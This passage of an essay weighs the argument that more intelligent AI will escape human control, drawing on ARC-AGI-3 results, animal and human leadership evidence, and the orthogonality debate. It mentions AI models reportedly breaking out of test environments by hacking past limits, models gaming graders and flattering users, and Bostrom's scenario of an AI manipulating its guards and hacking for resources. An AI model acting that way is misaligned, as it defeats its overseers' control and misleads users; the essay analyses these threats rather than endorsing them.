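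Memory made more difference than reasoning effort. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a run with the adapter beat Astra's best Standard run by 34 points, even though that run used the maximum reasoning setting. OpenAI had already argued for this kind of set-up in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 percent with OpenAI's own harness, which kept the reasoning and compressed old material.

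Newspapers widely compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, but those scores come from different harnesses. Comparing 62.7 percent with 7.8 percent shows how much the models improved. The 99.9 percent score is the better figure for what Astra can do when set up well, because a developer who wants a capable system has no reason to take away its memory. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts general settings open to every customer but rules out software made specially for the test.

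Specially made software can greatly raise a model's score. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 99 percent with Opus 4.8 and the stronger Fable 5, without changes to either model. The researchers had the models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened and use it to plan. ARC Prize hasn't verified the result, the games were the public ones, and whenever the first model scored below 80 the researchers ran a second model and kept the better result. Even so, some of the gap that looked like a limit of the models in the spring was probably a limit of the software around them. But in March, hand-crafted software had raised Opus 4.6 to 97.1 percent on a familiar game and left it at zero on an unfamiliar one.

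By November the leading models had closed the gap on this test. The scores below come from ARC Prize's results page. Its leaderboard accepts runs with either harness, so the rise from 62.7 to 100 can't be attributed to the models alone. In the older tests in the series, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the system works out a fixed pattern from examples.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
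| GPT-6.2 (17 November) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (10 November) | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (9 November) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Inkling 2 Small (5 November) | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (17 October) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Muse Spark Open (15 October) | 89.0% | 57.5% | 0.4% |

The lower half of the table resembles the spring results. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scores within two points of the leaders on the oldest test but far below any competent person on the newest. Evidently, a model can do well on fixed patterns without being able to explore an unfamiliar game well.

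There is also some doubt about how general the leaders' new ability is. Guanghan Ning runs Witness, a test made up of interactive puzzle games that developers can't see. According to The Decoder, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar puzzles, though his test can't show what Anthropic trained on.

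Astra's results are harder to dismiss. By September, ARC Prize was comparing Astra with the median human tester, an easier standard than the second-best of ten. Astra used fewer actions than the median tester on 96 percent of levels. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, in a statement that OpenAI published, called this "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". The Next Web notes that ARC Prize declined to conclude that Astra was AGI, which ARC Prize defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

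### Why human abilities look even

Drawings of AI's uneven abilities usually show human ability as a smooth line and AI ability as a spiky one. The human line is smooth because people are the unit of measurement. Suppose that in one minute a person can multiply one pair of long numbers and recognise 20 faces, while a machine can multiply 1,000 pairs and recognise 10 faces. If we score both relative to the person, the person gets 1 on each task and the machine gets 1,000 and 0.5. If we score both relative to the machine, the machine gets 1 on each task and the person gets 0.001 and 2, so the person's abilities look uneven.

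The forum post *Let’s stop making “Intelligence scale” graphs with humans and AI* gives an example in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 401 words when asked for exactly 269. Language models handle text in chunks that don't match words, so one commenter compared the task to asking a person to talk until they had used 269 words beginning with T. Another commenter expected a chimpanzee to beat an athletic man at choosing a safe path through the trees, which is a mental task as well as a physical one.

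Using the machine instead of people as the yardstick doesn't solve the problem of ranking them. The machine is still better at multiplication and worse at recognizing faces, so neither is ahead on every ability. Changing the yardstick does weaken the inference that AI must be a defective or unfinished mind because its abilities are uneven. But the control argument has a good reason to use people as the yardstick, since it is about whether people could hold their own against AI.

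Karpathy's contrast also survives, because people's scores on different tests are correlated whichever units the tests use.

### The case that weak areas will fill in

Once an AI's weakest abilities pass the human level, it is better than people at everything, so the ranking problem goes away even if its abilities are still uneven. A commenter on the forum post made the same point by asking how long it would be before AI was vastly better than experts at one thing and "merely far above them" at another.

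The main argument for expecting AI's weaknesses to fade is that many of those Karpathy and others pointed out in 2024 and early 2025 had gone by April 2026. A reader of the complaint about the 269 words tried the task on OpenAI's o3 and reported that it got the number right. The same reader pointed to another post about surprising AI failures, and noted that o3 came out the day after it and did much better on its examples than earlier models. The 269-word complaint also cited Gemini's trouble with a Pokémon game, but its writer then had to add that Gemini had already finished the game. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, told Metz that "the valleys in the technology are closing".

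Developers also have a strong incentive to fix whatever people complain about. A published test that machines fail gives every company a target and a way to measure progress. Robot control may be the next example. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, where Fable 5.1 had scored 27.6 percent about two months earlier. Anthropic adds that the new model improved even at robot tasks it was never explicitly trained on. If that is right, engineers' work on individual tasks isn't the only reason the gap is closing. Even in simulation, though, the model still often fails at things most adults find easy, such as handling objects.

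### The case that new weak areas will keep appearing

One reason to expect the unevenness to last is the way companies now improve their models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and much less well for creative writing or philosophy. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argues that people who are best at mathematics tend to learn other hard tasks easily, so a country could sensibly choose its most important officials by their marks in mathematics. He doubts that training AI in mathematics and coding improves its other abilities in the same way. Essay writing is an exception, which he attributes to the enormous amount of human writing available to learn from.

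If he is right, weaknesses should persist wherever answers are hard to check and examples are scarce. The problems Mollick found in Fable 5.2 with taste, judgement and knowing when to stop fit that description. Mitchell quotes a more basic reason from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who argued that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people". According to a summary of *The Shape of AI*, Mollick thinks memory and learning on the job have improved little and could keep AI from ever covering the full range of human tasks. The ARC-AGI-3 scores partly support this view. Astra reached the human level within a game just by keeping its own reasoning, but a person would also remember the game a week later.

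Training on what is measurable might even create weaknesses. In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, 2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu blames narrow metrics for models that cheat on tests, flatter users and confidently state wrong answers. thezvi similarly complains that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will like, which may not be what the user meant. He had thought this kind of trouble was over. OpenAI claimed substantial improvements in understanding users' intent when it launched the previous Astra in September, so a gap that seemed to be closing can apparently open again.

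Acemoglu concludes that the danger lies in distorted training, and says he has seen no compelling evidence that better-trained, better-monitored models will escape human control. That may be right about the models of 2026, but a system that pursues a flawed target with great skill is also hard to control, whether its taste is good or bad.

### What would tell the two apart

Mollick used the label "jagged AGI" in April 2025, in a passage that Willison (2025) reposted, and he uses it again for Fable 5.2. Between those two uses, the gaps moved from unreliable answers to poor judgement. People who expect the unevenness to end can point to the old gaps that closed, while those who expect it to last can cite the new ones that were found.

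Counting the gaps in AI abilities won't show whether the unevenness will last, because testers go looking for gaps. ARC-AGI-3 deliberately uses games that are easy for people and were hard for the AI systems of the time, and a determined designer could probably find such tasks for any system that isn't better than people at everything. A fairer test would draw everyday tasks at random, have ordinary people and AI systems do them under the same conditions, and have judges mark the results without knowing which are which. The share of tasks on which people do better should shrink towards zero if weak areas are filling in, and level off if new ones keep appearing.

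How long each new test lasts is also informative. ARC-AGI-3 lasted a little over five months before Astra, using the adapter, matched people on it. If AI matches people sooner on later versions that are just as hard for people, that would support the first expectation. So would gains that carry over to private tests like Witness, since a developer can't train for a test it has never seen. Opus 5's results in July were evidence against that expectation, and the models leading in November would need to be checked in the same way.

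Judgement is the most useful ability to watch, because the two expectations differ most there. If AI systems come to notice their own bad drafts without specific training, then progress in checkable subjects spreads to other areas, as it would if one ability lay behind them all. If judgement improves only after companies pay people to grade it, AI could still surpass people in nearly every area, but the order would depend on what developers chose to work on.

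## Whether smarter beings usually hold control

How quickly AI improves in its weak areas matters for premise 1 of the control argument. Premise 2, the control generalisation, is about cases that already exist, so we can check it against animals, families, companies and governments. In each case, we need to know who is in control, what they are better at, and whether that advantage is why they are in control.

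### Humans and other animals

People most often cite our own species. Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) quotes his account, in which the ancestors of modern gorillas, about ten million years ago, accidentally gave rise to the line that led to humans. He writes that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". Gorillas are much stronger than people, so strength can't explain the outcome.

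Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, makes a similar argument about chimpanzees, which the researcher Richard Ngo had named the second-species argument. Humans control the fate of chimpanzees, mainly because humans are more intelligent. So chimpanzees, given the choice, should have been careful about building humans, and people should be careful about building agents more intelligent than themselves. This conclusion is more modest than Hinton's, because it recommends care without saying that people will probably lose control.

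Carlsmith uses "more intelligent" to mean better at things like planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering. He deliberately leaves out success at achieving objectives, which would bring the question of who prevails into the definition. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) attributes human dominance over tigers and gorillas to our cognitive abilities, and warns about AIs that are well ahead of us "in every cognitive domain". Our lead over gorillas is nearly that broad, but today's AI systems don't have such a lead over us.

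Carlsmith himself calls the second-species argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet chimpanzees never controlled the fate of mice. Human control over other species also has limits, and it can be hard even to rid an old house of mice. It is also debatable whether intelligence best explains the control we do have, since a single person without education or tools would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

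People with brains about as large as ours lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed, and for most of that time they had little power over the fate of other species. Their power grew enormously while their brains stayed much the same, so the growth must have come from something else, chiefly the knowledge and tools that each generation passed on. Intelligence still seems to have been necessary, since chimpanzees had the same 100,000 years and never farmed. An AI system wouldn't need so long, because it can start from what people have already written down. Carlsmith notes that artificial agents could also form groups and invent technology.

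Carlsmith's example of mice also shows a problem with the wording of the generalisation that less intelligent beings rarely control more intelligent ones. Mice have never controlled chimpanzees, so this pair fits the generalisation, but only because neither species controls the other, as is usual in nature. In an invented set of 100 pairs of species, the smarter one might control the other in three pairs, the less smart one in one pair, and neither in the remaining 96. The less intelligent species would then have control in only 1 percent of all pairs, but in a quarter of the pairs where either species has control. A long list of animals that don't control cleverer animals therefore proves little. Because people start out in control of the AI systems they build, the relevant cases are those in which the less intelligent side began in charge.

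Some organisms without brains steer animals that have them. One parasitic fungus makes infected ants climb a plant and bite into it at a spot that suits the fungus before they die. Whether this refutes the generalisation depends on how control is defined. Under the definition that Chin and colleagues use, the fungus has no control because it sets no goals. But the ant has plainly lost control of itself, so a being can lose control to something far less intelligent.

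Controlling other species also doesn't guarantee outlasting them. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that evolutionary evidence undermines the belief that general intelligence is obviously valuable, because intelligence creates its own dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. The strongest objection it considers is that only an intelligent species could deliberately prevent a mass extinction. The paper answers that no species has yet shown it can do this.

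### Parents and children

Hinton compares the gap he expects between AI and its supervisors to the gap between an adult and a small child. The adult is ahead on nearly every mental ability, but is also bigger, has the money and has legal authority over the child. Those advantages can keep parents in charge without any lead in intelligence, as when a fourteen-year-old who reasons faster than her parents and beats them at chess still has to follow their curfew.

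Sometimes intelligence does explain a change of control within a family. When a parent develops dementia, a son or daughter may take over the bank account and decide where the parent will live. The law gives them this authority because the parent can no longer manage. This case supports Hinton, and it involves a very large difference in almost every ability.

Hinton's exception, the mother who responds to her baby, is explained by natural selection rather than intelligence. Mothers who cared for their babies had children who were more likely to survive and have children themselves. The baby didn't create the mother's motive to care. So the case shows that a much smarter being can reliably care about a less intelligent one, but not that the less intelligent one can create that motive, which is what Hinton wants AI companies to do.

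### Intelligence and leadership

Among people, researchers can measure intelligence before looking at who leads. *Intelligence and leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004) pooled 151 independent samples from 96 sources. The correlation between intelligence and leadership was 0.21 after correcting for unreliable measurement, and 0.27 after also correcting for range restriction. Range restriction makes correlations look smaller when a sample contains mostly people of similar ability, for example because an employer has already rejected the weakest applicants. The correlation was stronger when other people judged someone's intelligence than when the person took a written test. This may be because seeming clever helps people to lead, or because people seem cleverer once they are leaders.

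These are weak correlations. If intelligence and leadership both follow a bell curve, the chance that the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people is also the stronger leader is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the correlation. A correlation of 0.27 gives 59 percent, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. For the chance to reach 90 percent, so that the less intelligent person was "rarely" the stronger leader, the correlation would have to be about 0.95. And leadership in these studies covers who emerges as a leader and how well they do the job, which is not quite the same as who controls whom.

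A straight line may also be the wrong shape. Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, tested a theory that Simonton had published in 1985. Its main idea is that a leader needs to be clever enough that few members of the group can show the leader up, but not so clever that the others can't follow. In the theory, people can follow a leader who is up to about one standard deviation above them. (The standard deviation is the usual measure of spread, and on most IQ scales it is 15 points.) If z is how far the leader stands above the group's average, in standard deviations, and Φ(z) is the share of the group below the leader, then the leader's influence is

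[Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1)] − [1 − Φ(z)]

The first bracket is the share of people below the leader but close enough to follow, and the second is the share who are above and can criticise. The difference is largest, at 0.19, when z = 1/2 + ln 2, or about 1.2. It falls to 0.11 at two standard deviations and 0.02 at three.

To test this, Antonakis and his colleagues gave mid-level managers in multinational companies a 12-minute intelligence test. Subordinates, colleagues and bosses rated the managers' leadership anonymously, with an average of between seven and eight raters per manager. Full data existed for 171 of the 379 managers. In theory, the best leader is about 18 IQ points above the group. The researchers estimated that subordinates averaged 106, so they predicted that ratings would peak at 124. Ratings peaked at about 120 and were falling by 128. The curve bent downwards in this way for eight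 of the ten styles of good leadership they examined. The evidence for the fall is weak, though, because only about 14 of the 171 managers scored above 128 if their scores follow the bell curve that the study describes.

Taken literally, the theory predicts that a being far more intelligent than its group would have almost no influence over it, the reverse of what Hinton expects from a very large gap. But the theory describes influence over people who are free to ignore the leader. It also assumes that very clever leaders don't simplify what they say, because simplifying would look condescending to some people and unsophisticated to others. Antonakis and colleagues acknowledge that without this assumption, more intelligence would always help, though by less and less. An AI system can explain a plan one way to a child and another way to an engineer, and neither needs to hear the other version.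 So the predicted drop in influence at very high intelligence is a doubtful guide to AI, even if it is real among managers.

### Experts who take orders

Yann LeCun thinks human examples count against Hinton's view. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote in 2019 that the people who seek power are "rarely the smartest among us". Futurism's *Yann Thoughts* quotes him later saying that political, business and military leaders have advisers who are often smarter than they are, and asking why anyone would feel threatened by leading smarter machines.

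Swedish records allow a check on the first part of this claim. Sweden tested nearly all its young men for military service, and Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, linked the results to later careers. Each man got a cognitive score from 1 to 9 from a written test. Those who reached 5 or more also had an interview with a psychologist, who scored their suitability for leadership. In the male population as a whole the cognitive average was 5.1, with a standard deviation of 1.9. The averages for some occupations in 2011 were as follows:

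| Group | Cognitive score | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| Municipal councillors | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Chief executives of firms with 250 or more staff | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |

LeCun is right that the smartest people don't govern. Doctors scored about half a standard deviation above members of parliament. Municipal councillors, most of whom do the job in their spare time, run services that employ a fifth of the country's workforce. But politicians also score well above the average citizen, and the averages rise with the importance of the office. In this respect, the generalisation that smarter beings usually hold control is true as a tendency.

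People can also dispute who controls whom. Members of parliament are on average smarter than the voters they govern, which seems to support Hinton. But voters can remove them at the next election, so someone could equally cite them as an example of less smart people controlling smarter ones. Both descriptions are true, because parliament controls the tax rate and voters control who sits in parliament.

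The pattern is similar in business. *Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer) used the same military tests for 1.3 million Swedish men, of whom 26,000 went on to run a company. About 17 percent of the men scored higher on cognitive ability than the median chief executive of a large firm. Psychologists' personality scores best predicted who became a chief executive, followed by cognitive ability and then height. The median large-firm chief executive was in the top 5 percent on the three traits combined. Even so, men in managerial jobs who had better combinations but did not run a large company during the seven-year study outnumbered large-firm chief executives by more than 100 to one. The link with height does not show that tall people hold power because they are tall, and the weak link with intelligence deserves similar caution. Boards choose chief executives, and they may be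 looking for experience or for someone their members already know.

Humans lead gorillas in a wider range of abilities than experts lead the non-experts they work under. In the Swedish table, economists score higher than members of parliament on cognitive ability but lower on leadership. A minister's scientific adviser knows far more physics than the minister but may be much worse at winning a vote. An AI system that is excellent at mathematics but poor at judging what its user wants is more like the adviser than like a human among gorillas. LeCun's analogy is therefore somewhat persuasive for AI systems with uneven abilities, but less so for a system that no longer has such weaknesses.

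The analogy also depends on why advisers obey. They want their salary, they share most of their employer's values, and the employer can call on the law and on rival experts who would notice a plot. LeCun attributes obedience to drives and says engineers can give AI assistants a drive to submit. He and Zador point out that female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, and that female orangutans, which are intelligent and mostly solitary, don't seek dominance. They infer that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. In *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, someone who has run several companies replies that they never wanted to dominate anyone, and that people mostly seek money and power because they need them for other things, such as doing a good job for shareholders. If so, a being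 with no urge to dominate could still try to take control, and the animal examples are weak evidence that it wouldn't.

### Whether larger gaps change the result

Hinton's defenders can reply to all the human examples that the gap in intelligence between a minister and an adviser is tiny compared with the gap between a person and a chimpanzee, and that only large gaps decide who is in control. Hinton's June 2026 wording, which refers to a "much smarter" thing, suggests this reply.

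The leadership data fit the idea that small gaps in intelligence matter little. With a correlation of 0.27, someone one standard deviation more intelligent than another person has about a 58 percent chance of being the stronger leader, and someone two standard deviations ahead has a 65 percent chance. If the same straight-line relationship continued, the chance would reach 95 percent at a gap of about 8.3 standard deviations, or 125 IQ points. So a weak tendency among people is compatible with near certainty across a big enough gap. But the calculation goes far beyond the data, and past the point where IQ has a meaning. An IQ score reflects a person's rank among other people, and on a bell curve fewer than one person in a quadrillion would be 8.3 standard deviations above average, so no human population is large enough to define such a score.

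Rankings alone support part of the defence, because an AI that ranked above the cleverest person would be further ahead of an average person than any human is. But it might be only slightly further ahead, in which case the record of ministers and advisers would still be the best guide, or its lead might be as large as ours over chimpanzees. A ranking doesn't show which, just as it doesn't show whether an AI's lead over an adult is larger than the adult's lead over a five-year-old. The defence depends on the size of these leads, and there is no accepted unit for measuring them.

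Chimpanzees seem much more intelligent than mice, but they don't control mice. Someone who argues that a large enough gap in intelligence brings control must either claim that this gap is smaller than the one between chimpanzees and people, which requires a unit for measuring intelligence, or accept that something other than the gap's size matters. Perhaps humans crossed a threshold when they became able to talk and to build on what earlier generations had learned. That would explain why chimpanzees never controlled mice, and why differences among people, who are all past the threshold, matter so little. But then human control came from those particular abilities. An AI that shares them would be past the same threshold as we are, and we would need some other reason to think it would control us.

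### How many cases there are

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* quotes an earlier version of Hinton's claim, in which he said there was "not a good track record" of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. A track record is more convincing when it contains many independent cases. Human power over gorillas, tigers, chimpanzees and every other species that lives at our mercy counts as only one case, because we gained all of it through the same history of language, tools and farming.

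A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how much it matters whether we count each animal species separately or count the human rise to power as one case. If we begin with no idea how often something happens, and it has happened in all n of n independent trials, the rule puts the chance that it happens next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). A thousand species give 99.9 percent, while one rise to power gives 67 percent. The rule is crude and assumes that the next case is drawn from the same pool as the earlier ones, but it shows that the animal examples justify much less confidence than their number suggests. The human examples are far more numerous and more independent of one another, and they show a weak tendency, with many exceptions, for the smarter to hold control.

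AI may not belong in either pool. Carlsmith considers this a more important objection than the mice, because humans evolved without any steering by chimpanzees, whereas people can control many aspects of how they build and empower AI. Developers can, for example, select AI systems for obedience and test them before release. Parents raising a child cleverer than they are may be the closest familiar case of the less able side doing the training. They lose control of the child, usually on purpose, and many are well looked after in old age. But a child already has human feelings, so the parents' success tells us little about how well engineers could do the same with a machine.

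Carlsmith adds that it is a further question whether our control over the process will be enough, and that comparisons between evolution and machine learning are "somewhat sobering". Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet many people now use contraception. The companies whose AI systems broke out of their test environments in July 2026 were trying to contain them. These would be reasons to worry about the process even if the systems were no smarter than we are.

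People also defend the generalisation by explaining how the smarter side would win, which doesn't require a long track record. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of how speakers argue about AI risk, found six lines of reasoning from four speakers in which the gap in intelligence itself makes AI uncontrollable. On this view, a vastly more intelligent being can model, predict and exploit less intelligent ones, who therefore can't control it or bargain with it. The argument requires the AI to be good at predicting and exploiting people in particular, and to be in a position to act on its predictions. A system that can prove theorems no human can prove but misjudges what people want doesn't yet meet the first requirement.

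## Restating the argument in terms of particular abilities

When people say that a more intelligent being will outmanoeuvre us, they may mean that it is better at getting its way, or that it would do better on tests. Both meanings are a problem for the control argument. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalls telling someone that intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concedes that he had in effect defined intelligence as power, which would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived.

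If intelligence is the ability to get one's way, the control generalisation is almost true by definition, because beings who are better at getting their way are rarely controlled by beings who are worse at it. The argument then depends entirely on Premise 1, which becomes the forecast that AI systems will be better than people at getting their way, even against people who resist. That forecast is very close to the conclusion, and an AI's progress on Erdős's conjectures is hardly evidence for it.

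Patel's alternative defines intelligence as something like skill with abstract concepts and rotating shapes, which is roughly what tests measure. The best AI systems already do very well on many such tests, which supports premise 1. But the generalisation then becomes an empirical claim, and the evidence for it among people is weak. As he puts it, "The physicists are not running the world". He suspects that extreme power may correlate more with height than with this kind of intelligence. In the Swedish military records, however, cognitive ability predicted who became a chief executive better than height did, though running a company falls far short of extreme power.

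The control argument looks strongest to a reader who takes "more intelligent" to mean better at tests in premise 1 and better at getting one's way in premise 2. But the argument then needs a further premise, that whoever does better on the tests will also be better at getting their way.

Patel's inference about Stalin is too quick, which leaves room for a meaning between the two. Patel's definition mentions a wide range of domains, and Stalin had great power in one set of circumstances. Had Stalin started as a junior accountant in Ohio, he might have achieved little. We could compare two people's ability to achieve goals by imagining both in the same position, with the same money and allies, and repeating this for many positions. This ability differs from power, which also depends on where someone starts.

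The generalisation is then no longer true by definition. A chess grandmaster who starts without a queen will still beat a beginner, but will probably lose to another grandmaster. People start a queen ahead of AI, because they own the data centres, write the laws and can switch the machines off. Whether a more capable AI would escape their control depends on how much ability it takes to overcome that disadvantage.

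### Two meanings of intelligence in the case for existential risk

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, find a similar switch of meaning in the standard argument that AI threatens human survival. They reconstruct it like this:

- Singularity claim: superintelligent AI could realistically exist and would be out of our control.
- Orthogonality thesis: a being can have any goals, however intelligent it is.
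- Conclusion: humanity faces an existential risk from such AI.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis helps explain why losing control of AI systems could mean losing what people care about, since it implies that a very intelligent AI need not want anything we would approve of.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises, each in its own sense of "intelligence". The singularity claim uses Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect far beyond ours in virtually every domain of interest. They call this general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. In the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom uses the word to mean roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning, the skill of finding ways to reach whatever goals one already has. Because the premises use "intelligence" in different senses, Müller and Cannon conclude that the argument is invalid.

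They then try to repair the argument by using one meaning of intelligence throughout. They doubt that the orthogonality thesis holds if both premises are about general intelligence, because people can ask whether their goals are worth having and sometimes change them. A person whose parents taught them to care only about counting grains of sand could think it over and stop. An intellect far beyond ours should be able to do the same.

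If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, Müller and Cannon doubt the singularity claim. AlphaGo is superhuman at choosing Go moves but threatens nobody, because it knows nothing about the world beyond the board. In a scenario by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, a machine whose goal is to play chess as well as possible works out that electricity, computing power and its own survival would help, and that killing people might help too. To reason this way, it has to consider the world beyond the chessboard. Müller and Cannon compare a machine without this wider view to a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow an order, and a machine with it to a general, who may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. They see no reason why a machine that can take the general's view should be unable to ask whether winning at chess matters. It seems arbitrary to them that,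 on the standard picture, an advanced Go program can think that it can't win if someone turns it off, but not that some things matter more than winning.

Häggström (2021) replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He says that being able to consider a thought is different from concluding that it is true. A superintelligent system can consider the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, but it will reject the claim because it is intelligent. It can also consider the claim that killing all humans has negative utility. If it cares only about winning at Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins, and the claim is false whenever the killing does not reduce its wins.

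Reflection needn't change an AI's goal either, because the only standard the AI has for judging that goal is the goal itself. Suppose an AI wants only more paperclips and considers preserving ecosystems instead. It will choose whichever option leads to more paperclips, which will nearly always be to go on making them. Häggström allows for exceptions, such as a stronger AI offering it 10^17 paperclips in return for a change of goal.

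He admits that his reply fails if there are objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover and would then have to act on. He doubts that there are, but concedes that his reasoning is a little circular, since it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal. He adds that a risk only requires a probability above zero, and he puts the chance of an AI-related existential catastrophe within a hundred years at around 10 percent.

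Häggström has the stronger argument about what is possible. People reflect on their lives and still become monks, bankers and burglars, so being able to question a goal doesn't guarantee a good one. But his paperclip maker has a single fixed goal, and developers don't write such a goal into chatbots. They train them on vast amounts of text and on human feedback, and nobody knows whether the resulting system has a final goal or would keep it after reflection. Müller and Cannon could be right about some of these systems.

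The exchange leaves open how much instrumental intelligence an AI would need to be dangerous, and at which tasks. In a footnote, Häggström says that increasing an agent's intelligence means raising it on at least one dimension without lowering it on any other. By this dominance standard, an AI that is better than a person at some things and worse at others can't be ranked above that person, and his defence doesn't establish whether such an AI would be dangerous. AlphaGo is a more useful example, because however much it improved at Go, it would need other abilities to become a threat.

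### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, want to stop emphasizing intelligence. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, *AI as Normal Technology*, proposes splitting intelligence into "capability and power" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger 2025). Capability is what a system can do, and power is the ability to change one's environment. In their view, we need to study power to know how AI will affect the world.

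The newsletter essay *Existential and/or Normal Technology* explains how this changes the debate. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that a more capable model will be more powerful, so they focus on controlling it. Narayanan and Kapoor don't assume that capability leads to power. They expect safety to come from what stands between the two, such as institutions, incentives and regulation.

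A follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. An AI that became twice as good at chemistry, for example, would still need a laboratory, a permit and someone to deliver the materials. According to the guide, certain levels of capability are necessary for large effects on the world but not always sufficient. It also argues that people can control AI without first giving it human values, and that doing so doesn't look particularly hard.

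Patel similarly thinks that power among people comes mainly from the authority and trust that get many others to cooperate with you. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept the government that gives him his authority, regardless of how his mind works. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, although having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated companies to beat their rivals in the usual commercial ways, and doesn't expect a single AI to outthink everyone. One of his readers replies that physicists may lack power partly because they are bad with people, and that an AI could combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's social skills.

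Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, replies that human abilities evolved on the African savanna, where nothing rewarded the best possible forecasting, so he sees no reason to think we are near the maximum. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor answer that human ability isn't fixed by biology but grows with tools and training. They add that huge amounts of calculation don't give machines the decisive advantage in forecasting that they do in chess. They think a trained team with fairly simple software can forecast almost as accurately as possible.

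They may well be right about elections, since no amount of intelligence can predict what depends on chance. But a company would still have reason to worry if its AI were no better than its staff at forecasting elections but much better at finding holes in its security.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, another reply to the essay, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but rejects the inference that AI therefore resembles earlier technologies. It also argues that it is a serious mistake to think people can control AI without technical breakthroughs.

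Narayanan and Kapoor are right to separate capability from power, but some capabilities turn into power much more easily than others. The models that escaped from their test environments in July 2026, for example, hacked past the limits their developers had set. A firewall and a law that requires a licensing officer's signature are both external limits. A better hacker can get through the firewall, but getting the signature takes persuasion or fraud, and both limits will stop a system that can only prove theorems.

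### Lists of the abilities that matter

A control-relevant capability is an ability that would help an AI system avoid or override human control. Several researchers have tried to list these abilities, and their lists make it possible to state the control argument without saying that one mind is more intelligent than another.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gives an early list of six strategically important skills: improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. He explains what an AI could do with each. For instance, it might use social manipulation to win over the people guarding it, and it could use hacking to get computing power and steal money. In his view, an AI doesn't need to start with all six, because one that is good enough at improving itself can acquire the others.

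Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI asks for three properties at once:

- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, political strategy, engineering or persuasion.
- **Agentic planning.** It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** That model represents, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people.

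The word "some" in the definition of advanced capability lets systems with uneven abilities qualify. An AI could be very bad at political strategy and still qualify through its engineering ability, as long as it could also plan and understood what power would do for it.

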